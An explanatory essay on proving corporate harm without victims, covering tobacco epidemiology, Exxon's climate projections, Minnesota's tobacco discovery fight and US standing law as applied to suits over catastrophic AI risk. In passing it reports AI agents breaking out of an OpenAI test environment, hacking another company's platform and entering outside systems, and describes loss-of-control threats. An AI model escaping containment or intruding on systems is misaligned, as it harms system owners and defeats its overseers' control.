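# Exposing corporate harm before there are victims, with catastrophic AI risk as the test case

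## How tobacco and climate deception were proved

Most harmful products come to light through the people they have hurt. Smokers fell ill with lung cancer, researchers traced the disease to cigarettes, and smokers and US states sued the manufacturers. When a company creates a grave risk but has not yet hurt anyone, there is no patient to examine and no injured person to bring a claim. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are the current test case. Several of their chief executives have publicly warned that the technology could kill enormous numbers of people. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, a legal news article of September 2026, is about whether anyone can sue to prevent such a disaster. The answer depends on what made earlier exposures succeed. This section examines the proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer and the check of an oil company's own climate forecasts against the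 warming that followed.

### Lung cancer in twenty London hospitals

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Population growth and ageing fell far short of explaining the increase. Some physicians attributed it to better diagnosis, but recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. The two main remaining explanations were polluted air and tobacco smoke, both of which had become more common over the same decades.

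*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported the first large British test of whether smoking caused lung cancer. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a medical statistician, worked in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, which finds causes by comparing people exposed to something with people who are not. They asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of patients who came in with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. Four almoners, as hospital social workers were then called, visited these patients and asked a fixed list of questions about their smoking. For every lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, in the same hospital at about the same time. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who are already sick and look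 back at what they did.

The study compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 controls. Nearly every man in 1940s London had smoked at some point, so non-smokers were rare in both groups. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 male controls (4.2%). Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of the cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

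Much of the paper looks for other explanations of this result. The interviewers almost always knew which cancer a patient had, so they might have pressed the lung patients harder or written down higher figures. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. The smoking habits they recorded for this group matched those of the other patients without the disease. The illness could not have caused the smoking, because patients had always taken it up before their symptoms began, and Doll and Hill could think of no common cause that would produce both smoking and a cancer decades later. They concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in the disease.

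Doll and Hill reached that conclusion without knowing how smoke causes cancer. The only known carcinogen in it was arsenic, and the evidence against arsenic was weak. Separate animal experiments with tobacco tar strengthened the case. Doll and Hill also reported, without explaining it, that patients who inhaled seemed to run no greater risk than those who did not, which counted against their conclusion. A large enough difference between two well-matched groups could support the conclusion even though the mechanism was unknown.

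The finding did not persuade many people at the time. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, recounts that Doll was surprised by how reluctant cancer researchers and physicians were to accept it. In an interview archived by Cancer World (2017), Doll recalled that he and Hill saw no point in repeating the same study and chose a different method. They would record people's smoking habits first and then wait to see who died.

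Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill chose to study doctors mainly because doctors had to stay on the medical register to practise, which made them easy to trace. In 1951 they collected smoking histories from 34,439 male British doctors. Within two and a half years, 37 of the men had died of lung cancer, all of whom had smoked. The study ran until 2001. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) found that men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died on average about ten years younger than men who never smoked.

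### From a death rate to one person's illness

Epidemiologists summarise such comparisons as a relative risk (RR), which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. An RR of 1 means that exposure makes no difference, and an RR of 2 means that it doubles the rate. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports the doctors' lung cancer deaths over the full fifty years by smoking habit. Those figures form the first column below, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

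| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 16.9 | 1 | – |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 | 87% |
| 15–24 a day | 233.8 | 13.8 | 93% |
| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 | 96% |
| All current cigarette smokers | 249.0 | 14.7 | 93% |

The hospital study's counts of male smokers and non-smokers imply a ratio of about 14, close to the 14.7 found by a different method, which followed another group for half a century. Doll and Hill also estimated that the heaviest smokers had "approximately 50 times" the risk of non-smokers, which turned out to be about twice too high. They had called that estimate speculative, and it rested on a handful of non-smokers with cancer.

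A relative risk describes a group, while a lawsuit usually concerns one person. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US judges, separates general causation (can this agent cause the disease?) from specific causation (did it cause this patient's disease?) and assigns epidemiology to the general question. The bridge between them is the probability of causation. Suppose unexposed people fall ill at a rate of r. Exposed people fall ill at RR × r. Of those cases, r would have occurred anyway, so the exposure accounts for the remaining (RR − 1) × r. Dividing the extra cases by all the cases among the exposed, r cancels out:

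probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

At an RR of 2, this comes to 1/2, or 50%. One in every two exposed patients would have been ill anyway, and nobody can tell which. At an RR of 10, it comes to 9/10, or 90%.

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff (the person who sues) has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. That makes an RR of 2 a natural threshold. A federal court in California reasoned this way in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a paralysing nerve disorder in people who had received the swine flu vaccine, according to a passage reproduced on a lawyer's blog, Schachtman Law (2011). The blog also lists a 1999 appeals court decision that rejected a similar "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The formula assumes that exposure only adds cases. If exposure also brings forward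 illnesses that would have come later anyway, the true share is higher than the formula gives.

Regulators can act on weaker evidence of causation than courts can. *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (Tortini, 2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's observation that an agency may restrict a toxic substance when the probability of a causal link is very low, whereas a court must require a probability of more than 50%. A court also cannot put off its decision until the science improves, because the law requires a ruling whether or not anyone knows the true cause (Dreyer, *An epidemiologic view of causation*, 1994).

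All of these calculations require cases to count. For a disaster that has never happened, the death rate is zero among both the exposed and the unexposed, so the ratio of the two rates is undefined.

### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Climate researchers faced a similar difficulty because Earth has only one atmosphere, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. They instead made comparisons over time, such as checking a 1982 forecast against the temperatures recorded afterwards.

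In 2015 journalists published internal memos about global warming from the oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since its 1999 merger with Mobil). In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists for numerical forecasts. Twelve of the documents, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 distinct temperature projections. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and reported the other four from outside work.

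Supran and colleagues digitised the graphs and compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication date to 2019, or to its own end date if that came earlier. They compared both the warming per decade and the warming per unit of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. They used the second measure because a forecaster can get the physics right and still miss the temperature by misjudging future emissions. A projection passed if its difference from the observations was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

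Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed the test on warming per decade. Of the six that failed, two forecast too much warming and four too little. When each graph or table was counted once, instead of counting its high and low emissions scenarios separately, 10 of 12 passed (83%). On the test against radiative forcing, 75% passed by either count. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government models of the period.

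They also calculated a skill score, which measures how much better a forecast is than assuming that temperature will not change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast worse than "no change" scores below zero. The projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72% to 75%, depending on the test. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time. A graph in an internal Exxon briefing from 1982, marked as proprietary, scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the stricter pass-or-fail test.

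Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to examine their method closely. The documents came from public archives, including the company's own, and the temperature records are also public, so a critic could repeat the calculations. A more serious limit is that projections can't be scored until enough time has passed. The shorter the period a projection covered, the more uncertain its score, because year-to-year weather obscures a short trend. Nobody could have scored the 1982 graph in 1985. An accurate forecast is also not in itself a deception, so Supran and colleagues compared the projections with the company's public statements. Dozens of US cities, counties and states have filed suits that variously allege deceit and responsibility for climate damage.

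### Victims, a data series, plaintiffs and documents

The tobacco and climate cases had four things in common. Both had victims: smokers in one, and communities facing the costs of a warmer climate in the other. Both had long data series that the companies did not control, because government registrars counted the deaths and scientists kept the temperature records for reasons unrelated to litigation. Both also had plaintiffs with a reason to sue and internal documents that people could compare with the companies' public statements.

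Victims can obtain a company's documents by suing it for a tort, which is a wrong that causes injury. They sue for damages, meaning money to make up for the loss, and during the stage called discovery each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. The tobacco companies' files came out this way, most of all in a suit by the state of Minnesota. Many suits end before a verdict in a settlement, in which the parties agree to end the case in exchange for money or promises. Almost every US state sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s, and the resulting settlements cost it hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how it could market cigarettes.

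Statistical evidence and internal documents emerged in a different order in each case. Tobacco plaintiffs had the statistics decades before they had the documents. Journalists found Exxon's memos eight years before researchers systematically scored the company's climate projections.

A catastrophe caused by AI would arrive differently, because its victims and the data on it might appear on the same day. A catastrophe here means a single event of very large harm; US state laws on AI set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The companies under discussion are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models and which the state laws identify by the computing power they use. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX) in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint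 for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes two kinds of danger. One is misuse, in which people use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. The groups want a court order rather than damages. They allege that loss of control has already begun on a small scale, citing incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into outside computer systems.

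### Is AI the next tobacco?

Lawyers, journalists and politicians have been comparing AI companies with cigarette makers all year. The comparison starts from present injuries. In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and more than 20 other suits were already pending against the company. According to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, the tobacco suits succeeded because plaintiffs showed that the industry had known of the danger and hidden it, and discovery could turn up the same kind of evidence about AI. State officials are reusing the tobacco plaintiffs' methods. On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in coordinated cases with shared lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of the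 claims echo those that the social media company Meta had settled in August.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the tobacco and AI industries behave in opposite ways. When cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, they agreed to call for more research, and they came to defend themselves by casting doubt on the evidence. AI executives instead talk up the danger, but place it in the future. Kayser-Bril thinks warnings about the end of civilisation drew politicians' attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and helped weaken the European Union's AI Act.

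The timing fits, but the motive is an inference. Kayser-Bril cites no internal document showing such a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than secretly agreed on it. The charge, made in April 2026, that the warnings owe more to films than to facts also looks weaker now, because that summer AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. But the observation about denial still holds, and it matters for anyone hoping to repeat the tobacco cases. Cigarette companies' files could shock jurors because the companies had said the opposite in public. An AI executive's memo calling the technology dangerous would largely repeat what that executive says in interviews.

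VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that product liability suits depend on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company knew of it, so every public warning a company has made is already evidence for plaintiffs. The defence will answer that the companies, unlike cigarette makers, spoke openly and worked to protect users. Both arguments require an injury. The families suing over chatbots have one, and their cases resemble the tobacco cases, but the groups suing in San Francisco over a future catastrophe are trying to sue without one. VandeHei and Allen also expect company lawyers to press executives to say less from now on. If the lawyers succeed, outsiders will lose the only kind of evidence about catastrophic risk that they have so far obtained without a lawsuit.

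## How tobacco litigation brought out the industry's documents

In August 1994, Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the leading US cigarette makers, their British affiliates and two industry bodies. The case settled in May 1998, just before it went to the jury, and by then the companies had handed over between 33 and 35 million pages. In *Decades of Deceit* (1999), the plaintiffs' lawyers Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton describe how they obtained the documents, writing from the winning side. The Minnesota Court of Appeals set out the court record, which includes the companies' side, in *State Ex Rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc* (2000). The main figures in the two accounts agree closely.

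### Forty years of suits that produced little

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, but for three decades they obtained almost no internal papers. The companies argued at first that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, which went to trial in 1960, the jury found for the companies, and the appeals court held that a manufacturer is not liable for dangers that could not be known. R.J. Reynolds already had in its files a 1953 survey by its scientist Claude Teague, which concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The survey would have made it much harder to call the danger unforeseeable. Ciresi and colleagues are sure it would have changed the verdict, but it might not have, because Teague was summarising published research.

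By the 1980s cigarette packets carried health warnings, and the companies argued that everybody knew the risk and smokers had chosen to take it. They also made suing very expensive. One R.J. Reynolds lawyer wrote in 1988 that the company won its cases by making the other side spend all its money. That year a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award in 1990, and the family dropped the suit in 1992. A year later their law firm asked to withdraw from a related case because of the cost.

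These suits did bring out some industry documents. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports about 1.7 million pages from *Cipollone* and the other injury suits of the 1980s. In 1996 a Florida smoker, Grady Carter, won $750,000 from Brown & Williamson after his jury saw documents that a paralegal had leaked. An appeals court overturned that award too, and Carter collected only after Florida's highest court restored it in 2000.

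### What changed when a state sued

The defences that tobacco companies had used against individual smokers were poorly suited to lawsuits brought by states. A state had never chosen to smoke, and it had no smoking habits or medical history for company lawyers to spend weeks asking about. The companies also had little hope of exhausting a state's funds.

Minnesota brought two main kinds of claim, as the tobacco-control group ANSR explains in *Minnesota 1998 Tobacco Settlement*. In the first, the state and Blue Cross sought to recover what they had spent on treating smoking-related illness. The second was for consumer fraud, on the grounds that the companies had lied about the hazards of smoking and marketed cigarettes to children. The companies tried to have Blue Cross removed from the case because its losses were only indirect. In 1996 the Minnesota Supreme Court dismissed the insurer's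 tort claim but let its consumer-protection and antitrust claims go ahead, because those statutes allowed a broader range of plaintiffs to sue than tort law did.

*Tobacco Medicaid Litigation* (Levy, 1997), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the states' lawsuits were unfair, noting that no smoker had received damages in forty years. Levy mainly criticised Florida, which had passed a statute removing the companies' traditional defences before suing them. The objection is weaker against Minnesota's fraud claims, which relied on existing consumer laws.

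### Finding the documents

When discovery began, the companies first offered only the documents they had already produced in other cases, and many observers thought this was enough. Minnesota's lawyers refused. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and ended up producing more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million.

The companies repeatedly resisted disclosure. Their lawyers said they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive". Philip Morris held some of its most sensitive research at a laboratory in Cologne and argued that it did not have to search the files of foreign affiliates. A handwritten note in the files of its former research director, Thomas Osdene, contained instructions to ship all documents to Cologne and keep them there. When asked about the note, Osdene invoked his constitutional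 right against self-incrimination. The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, called the company's failure to search the affiliates' files an "egregious attempt to hide information". American Tobacco defied an order to produce research papers, and Fitzpatrick later told the jury that it could assume the missing information was unfavourable.

Millions of pages are of little use without a way to search them. In the 1980s, in response to *Cipollone*, company lawyers had begun building indexes of papers on smoking and health. R.J. Reynolds said its index had cost $90 million. The companies argued that the indexes were work product, which is material lawyers prepare for litigation. The other side can obtain work product only by showing a substantial need, and can almost never see the parts that reveal a lawyer's opinions.

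Fitzpatrick split the indexes along that line. He ordered the companies to hand over the factual entries, such as each document's title, date, author and recipients, and let them black out anything that reflected a lawyer's judgement. He reasoned that with millions of entries, the choice of documents would not reveal anyone's strategy. He also calculated that without the indexes, five lawyers reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to get through the nine million pages the companies then expected to produce.

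The dispute lasted sixteen months and required eight orders from Fitzpatrick. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case, and they produced the indexes in June 1996. Even with the indexes, Minnesota's team read the documents page by page. They copied 1% to 2% of the Minneapolis collection for possible use at trial, and every other state that was suing obtained a copy of that selection.

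### When fraud defeats privilege

The state now knew much more about which documents existed, but the companies withheld about 230,000 of them as privileged. Privilege lets people keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret, so that they can speak freely when they seek legal advice. Many of these documents did not look like legal advice. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 19,000 documents about scientific research, around 40% of its claims. The company said one of its scientists, Frank Colby, had written more than 2,500 reports as a consultant to its legal department. Colby testified that he had analysed the research for the whole company, and that the work "was channeled through the lawyers".

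Minnesota argued that scientific findings are not legal advice, so sending them to a lawyer does not make them privileged. It also argued that under the crime-fraud exception, even a privileged document loses its protection if the client used the lawyer to further a crime or fraud. Under Minnesota law, the party seeking a document has to make an initial showing that the communication furthered a crime or fraud and was closely related to it.

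That left the state trying to prove fraud without having read the withheld papers. It used the documents the companies had already produced and their logs of what they were withholding. "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a newspaper advertisement the companies ran in January 1954, promised support for research into tobacco and health and a new research committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. A 1972 memorandum from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Other papers showed that industry lawyers chose some research projects themselves. When the council's scientific director did not like a proposal, the lawyers could fund it privately and claim privilege over the results.

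On 9 May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that the state had made the required showing. He held that the companies had a duty to research the safety of their product and to warn customers, and that they could not advertise favourable research while claiming privilege over unfavourable research. The threshold was low, and he cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*.

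Fitzpatrick then had to decide which documents the ruling covered. The companies were withholding about 150,000, and he estimated that a quick look at each would take one person more than six years. He had the parties sort them into categories. A special master, a lawyer he had appointed in March to assist the court, would read a sample from each category and hear the companies' objections. The special master applied a stricter test: whether fraud was more likely than not. The companies replied that the state had to prove every element of fraud, including that people had relied on the false statements. The special master rejected this, partly because the consumer laws under which Minnesota was suing did not require proof of reliance. Minnesota's decision to sue under those laws in 1994 made the privilege fight easier to win three years later.

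In February 1998, during the trial, the special master upheld the companies' claims in ten of the fourteen categories. He recommended releasing the other four, which held about 39,000 documents, or 17% of the total. They covered scientific research, projects run by lawyers, public statements on health, and papers that other courts had found unprotected or that the state had selected for individual review. Minnesota's lawyers also complained that the companies had sorted hundreds of papers on nicotine and addiction into the protected categories. After checking a sample, the special master could not attribute this to chance, and Fitzpatrick released 458 more documents.

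The companies objected that no judge had read most of the documents. Because the rulings relied on a sample, some genuine legal advice may have been released. But the Minnesota Supreme Court said that reviewing every document was practically impossible. On 6 April 1998, about a month before the trial ended, the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the procedure in 2000.

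One of the newly released papers was a 1955 report by an R.J. Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, on studies of smoking and lung cancer. It cited research putting the risk for the heaviest smokers at "approximately 50 times" that of non-smokers, the same figure Doll and Hill had published in 1950. An outside scientist could have found almost everything in the report in a library, but it was damaging because the company had known of this research in 1955 and still publicly denied the link decades later.

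### Two kinds of proof at trial

The two claims needed different evidence. The state and Blue Cross sought $1.77 billion for health-care costs, so they had to show that smoking caused disease and calculate how much of the medical bill it accounted for. Jonathan Samet of Johns Hopkins University testified on the diseases, and statisticians estimated the costs from patient records, including 60 million from Blue Cross alone, according to the Minnesota Daily's *State explains its $1.77 billion tobacco claim*. The witnesses spent a week on the calculation. McCallum (1998), in *Week of Stats...at tobacco trial*, considered most of it the least riveting testimony of the trial, with none of the intriguing industry documents.

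A state suing over a whole population's medical bills does not need to show which patients smoking made ill, which is a difficulty in individual smokers' suits. The study of British doctors put smoking's share of lung cancers among current cigarette smokers at about 93%, so if the cases cost about the same to treat, a state can claim 93% of the total cost. Minnesota's model covered many more diseases, and the companies argued that it included too many. The Minnesota Daily's *Defendants seek to introduce state's tobacco-related investments in trial* reported that their statistician, William Wecker, testified that the model counted haemorrhoids, schizophrenia and broken bones among smokers.

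The consumer-fraud claims rested mainly on the difference between what the companies had said and what they knew. Three British scientists who toured the US industry in 1958 had reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Forty years later Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified that he did not know whether smoking had killed anybody. The state did not have to link either statement to a particular patient's illness or to a medical bill.

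Even so, the fraud claims depended indirectly on epidemiology. The companies' denials were misleading because good evidence, most of it statistical, showed that smoking caused cancer. The British visitors reported that scientists in the United States generally no longer seriously doubted the correlation. Without the studies, company scientists would have had much less to admit in private.

### Settlement as a means of publication

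The companies settled on 8 May 1998, agreeing to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. The total was more than three times what the plaintiffs had claimed for health-care costs, although they were also seeking punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The companies said they could not get a fair trial because the judge was biased and Minnesota's consumer laws were tougher than those of many other states, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). The privileged papers had arrived only a month earlier and probably added to the pressure to settle, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

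Because the case settled, the jury never decided whether the companies had committed fraud. But the state won terms that a jury could not have imposed, as the Minnesota Daily pointed out. The companies had to disband the Council for Tobacco Research and stop paying film-makers to show smoking. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion* reported that they also had to pay to keep a depository of their documents open for ten years.

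Documents produced in discovery do not automatically become public. A 1995 order in the Minnesota case let each side mark its documents confidential, and a settlement that left the order in place could have kept many of them secret indefinitely. Three things made the files public.

In March 1998 the companies asked Fitzpatrick to unseal most of the collection, to honour promises that their executives had made to Congress. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, called the request a public relations ploy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data*, Fitzpatrick agreed to it but excluded trade secrets and papers still under dispute. Congress then subpoenaed the 37,000 released documents that belonged to the US companies and put all but 39 of them online.

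The settlement lifted confidentiality from some of the remaining papers and allowed the state to ask for the release of others, including the indexes. Fitzpatrick granted the state's request in November 1998, and the companies' appeal failed in 2000. The lead lawyer, Michael Ciresi, complained in MPR News' *Minnesota's landmark tobacco settlement is 20 years old* (2018) that one governor had taken about a billion dollars of the settlement money to fill a budget gap.

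The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 extended public access to the industry's documents beyond Minnesota. More than 40 states had sued the tobacco companies by then, and 46 joined it. The agreement required the companies to put documents from the states' lawsuits on websites at their own expense until 2010, and to close the Tobacco Institute.

The US government had brought its own case in 1999. In 2000 the judge, Gladys Kessler, threw out its claims for medical costs but kept the claim that the companies had broken a federal racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public. In 2006 she found that they had, making the formal finding of fraud that the Minnesota settlement had left open. She awarded no damages. She also ordered the companies to keep sending papers to the Minnesota depository, according to MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota*.

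### How researchers use the archive

By 2008 the public collections held more than 47 million pages, most of them searchable online through a library at the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers usually start by searching for a few names, then search for the new names and terms they find in the results, a method called snowball sampling. McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone (2008), in *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, used it to reconstruct, from about 1,000 documents, the activities of an international body that seven tobacco companies had set up in 1977. The body commissioned a study of tobacco consumption, which found that higher prices reduced smoking. When the consultants refused to drop the finding, the body withheld it from the European Commission.

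*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the ... Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) examines how companies tried to influence a 2001 scientific report on supposedly safer cigarettes. The researchers put about 1,000 industry documents in date order and compared them with 80 files from the institution that had produced the report. The files showed that Philip Morris had carefully planned how to gain access to the committee. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the files could not show whether this changed the committee's conclusions.

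An archive like this contains only what the companies kept and the courts released. McDaniel and colleagues warn that the industry had a history of destroying documents, so their account probably understates what happened. The Minnesota papers include notes of a 1986 meeting at British American Tobacco about a "spring clean" of loose papers before any lawsuit.

### What each stage needed

A company that has not yet hurt anyone could face only some of the stages of Minnesota's case. The last column of the table is a judgement about which ones.

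| Stage | What it consumed in Minnesota | Could it run without victims? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that survives dismissal, 1994–1996 | Health-care costs for the money claim; misleading statements for the fraud claim; about two years | Fraud claim only |
| Document requests, 1995–1997 | A surviving claim; repeated court orders; enough lawyers to read 33 to 35 million pages | Yes |
| The indexes, 1995–1996 | Sixteen months and eight court orders; databases that had cost one company $90 million | In principle, but these indexes existed because injured smokers had sued |
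| The privilege fight, 1996–1998 | Evidence of deception from papers already produced; more than twenty court orders | Yes, with evidence of deception |
| Trial, January to May 1998 | Disease statistics and patient bills for the money claim; internal documents for the fraud claim | Fraud claim only |
| Settlement, May 1998 | The threat of a very large award | Doubtful, since most of the threat came from the cost of illness |
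| Public archive, 1998 onwards | Court orders, a congressional subpoena and the industry's money | Yes, once the documents are out |

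## Why an injury lawsuit cannot begin before the injury

Minnesota could sue the cigarette makers because smokers had already fallen ill and the state had paid for their treatment. Suppose a schoolteacher in Ohio, who has never lost anything to an AI system, believes the executives who say the technology could kill her. She sues a frontier developer in federal court, seeking damages for the danger she faces and an order that stops the company from training more capable models. Most of the lawyers in Law360's article on such suits doubted that they could work, and the case law supports their doubts.

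### Standing in federal court

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing. This requires a concrete injury that affects the plaintiff personally and has already happened or is imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the defendant, and a ruling must be able to remedy it.

The leading case on feared injuries is *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that widened the government's power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Their work involved calling and writing to people the government would probably want to monitor, but they could not show that it had intercepted any of their communications. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on guessing that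 the government would target one of the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting the contact's communications, and catch one that included a plaintiff.

Uncertainty builds up quickly along such a chain. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following the last, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The teacher's chain is at least as long. The company has to build a much more capable model, its safeguards have to fail, somebody (or the model itself) has to cause a disaster, everyone has to fail to stop it in time, and she has to be among the victims.

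Some of the *Clapper* plaintiffs had flown abroad to speak to contacts in person, and argued that the cost of these trips was a present injury. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), choosing to spend money to reduce a possible future injury does not create standing either. Otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money, and the teacher could do so by building a shelter.

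Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interceptions very likely and pointed out that courts had often accepted less than certainty. The majority acknowledged in a footnote that some earlier cases had required only a "substantial risk", and the Court has since repeated that alternative. The substantial-risk standard is the teacher's best argument, but the danger from a model that nobody has built yet looks remote, and by the time it looks imminent a court may have only days to act.

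Her claim for damages fails under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold lenders an alert that flagged customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The alert compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez on credit after seeing such an alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false flag. In the period the suit covered, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders and kept the reports on the other 6,332 in its files.

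The Court, again by five to four, held that only the 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the false alerts. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* (2021), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains the reasoning by comparison with defamation. Sending someone a false report resembles publishing a libel, which courts have long treated as an injury, while an unsent report resembles a libel left in a drawer. The other 6,332 also argued that TransUnion could have sent their reports at any time. The Court replied that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) but cannot by itself support a claim for damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the plaintiffs to a woman who drives home safely just ahead of a reckless driver and has no grounds to sue the driver.

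The teacher can then seek only an injunction, and the risk must still be imminent and substantial. She must also trace that risk to this defendant. Several companies are training models of similar ability, some outside the United States, and a judge may ask how stopping one would make her safer. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though a ruling could slow global warming only slightly. She could cite that case, but Massachusetts was already losing coastline.

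### Exposure without illness

State courts set their own rules on standing, so the teacher might sue again in one. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent that the ruling would send such claims to state courts. But the teacher would still have to show that the company committed a tort, and the most obvious one, negligence, requires actual harm.

Courts apply that requirement strictly even when the danger is well measured, as an asbestos case shows. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North railway, spent about an hour each working day for three years removing asbestos insulation beneath Grand Central Terminal in New York. The dust covered him and his colleagues so thickly that people called them the snowmen of Grand Central. He had no symptoms, but his expert witnesses put his added risk of dying of cancer at 1% to 5%. He sued for his distress and for the cost of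 regular check-ups.

In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997) the Supreme Court rejected both claims as he had made them. Buckley was suing under a federal law for railway workers, so the ruling binds only such cases, but its reasoning has influenced state courts. Breyer, this time writing for the majority, worried that judges could not tell serious fears from trivial ones. Tens of millions of Americans had been in contact with asbestos, and paying all of them could use up money that people with cancer would need. In 2003 the Court allowed railway workers to sue over their fear of cancer because they were already ill with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

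States disagree about whether people exposed to a hazard can recover the cost of medical monitoring without proof of illness. New Jersey's highest court allowed it in 1987 for residents whose wells a town landfill had polluted, reasoning that the need for tests was itself a present loss the polluter had caused. California and West Virginia followed in the 1990s. Michigan refused in 2005. New York refused in 2013, when long-term smokers without cancer asked Philip Morris to pay for lung scans. Much like Breyer, New York's judges reasoned that removing the requirement of a physical injury could allow tens of millions of people to sue. Vermont's legislature created a right to monitoring in 2022.

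Even states with generous medical-monitoring rules would be of little use to the teacher. Their courts generally require proof of significant exposure to a known hazard, a raised risk of a particular disease, and a test that can catch it early. No medical test could warn her of an AI catastrophe. The closest equivalent would be to make the company pay outside experts to test its models, but no state's monitoring rule covers that. California also limits claims for fear. Under its Supreme Court's ruling in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a healthy person exposed to a carcinogen through ordinary negligence can recover damages for fear of cancer only if the cancer is more likely than not to develop.

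She could not prove causation either. Buckley's experts could estimate his risk because other asbestos workers had died and researchers had counted the deaths. No one has died in an AI catastrophe, so experts have no such deaths from which to estimate the probability of causation. If such a catastrophe could kill people anywhere, there would also be no unexposed group for comparison.

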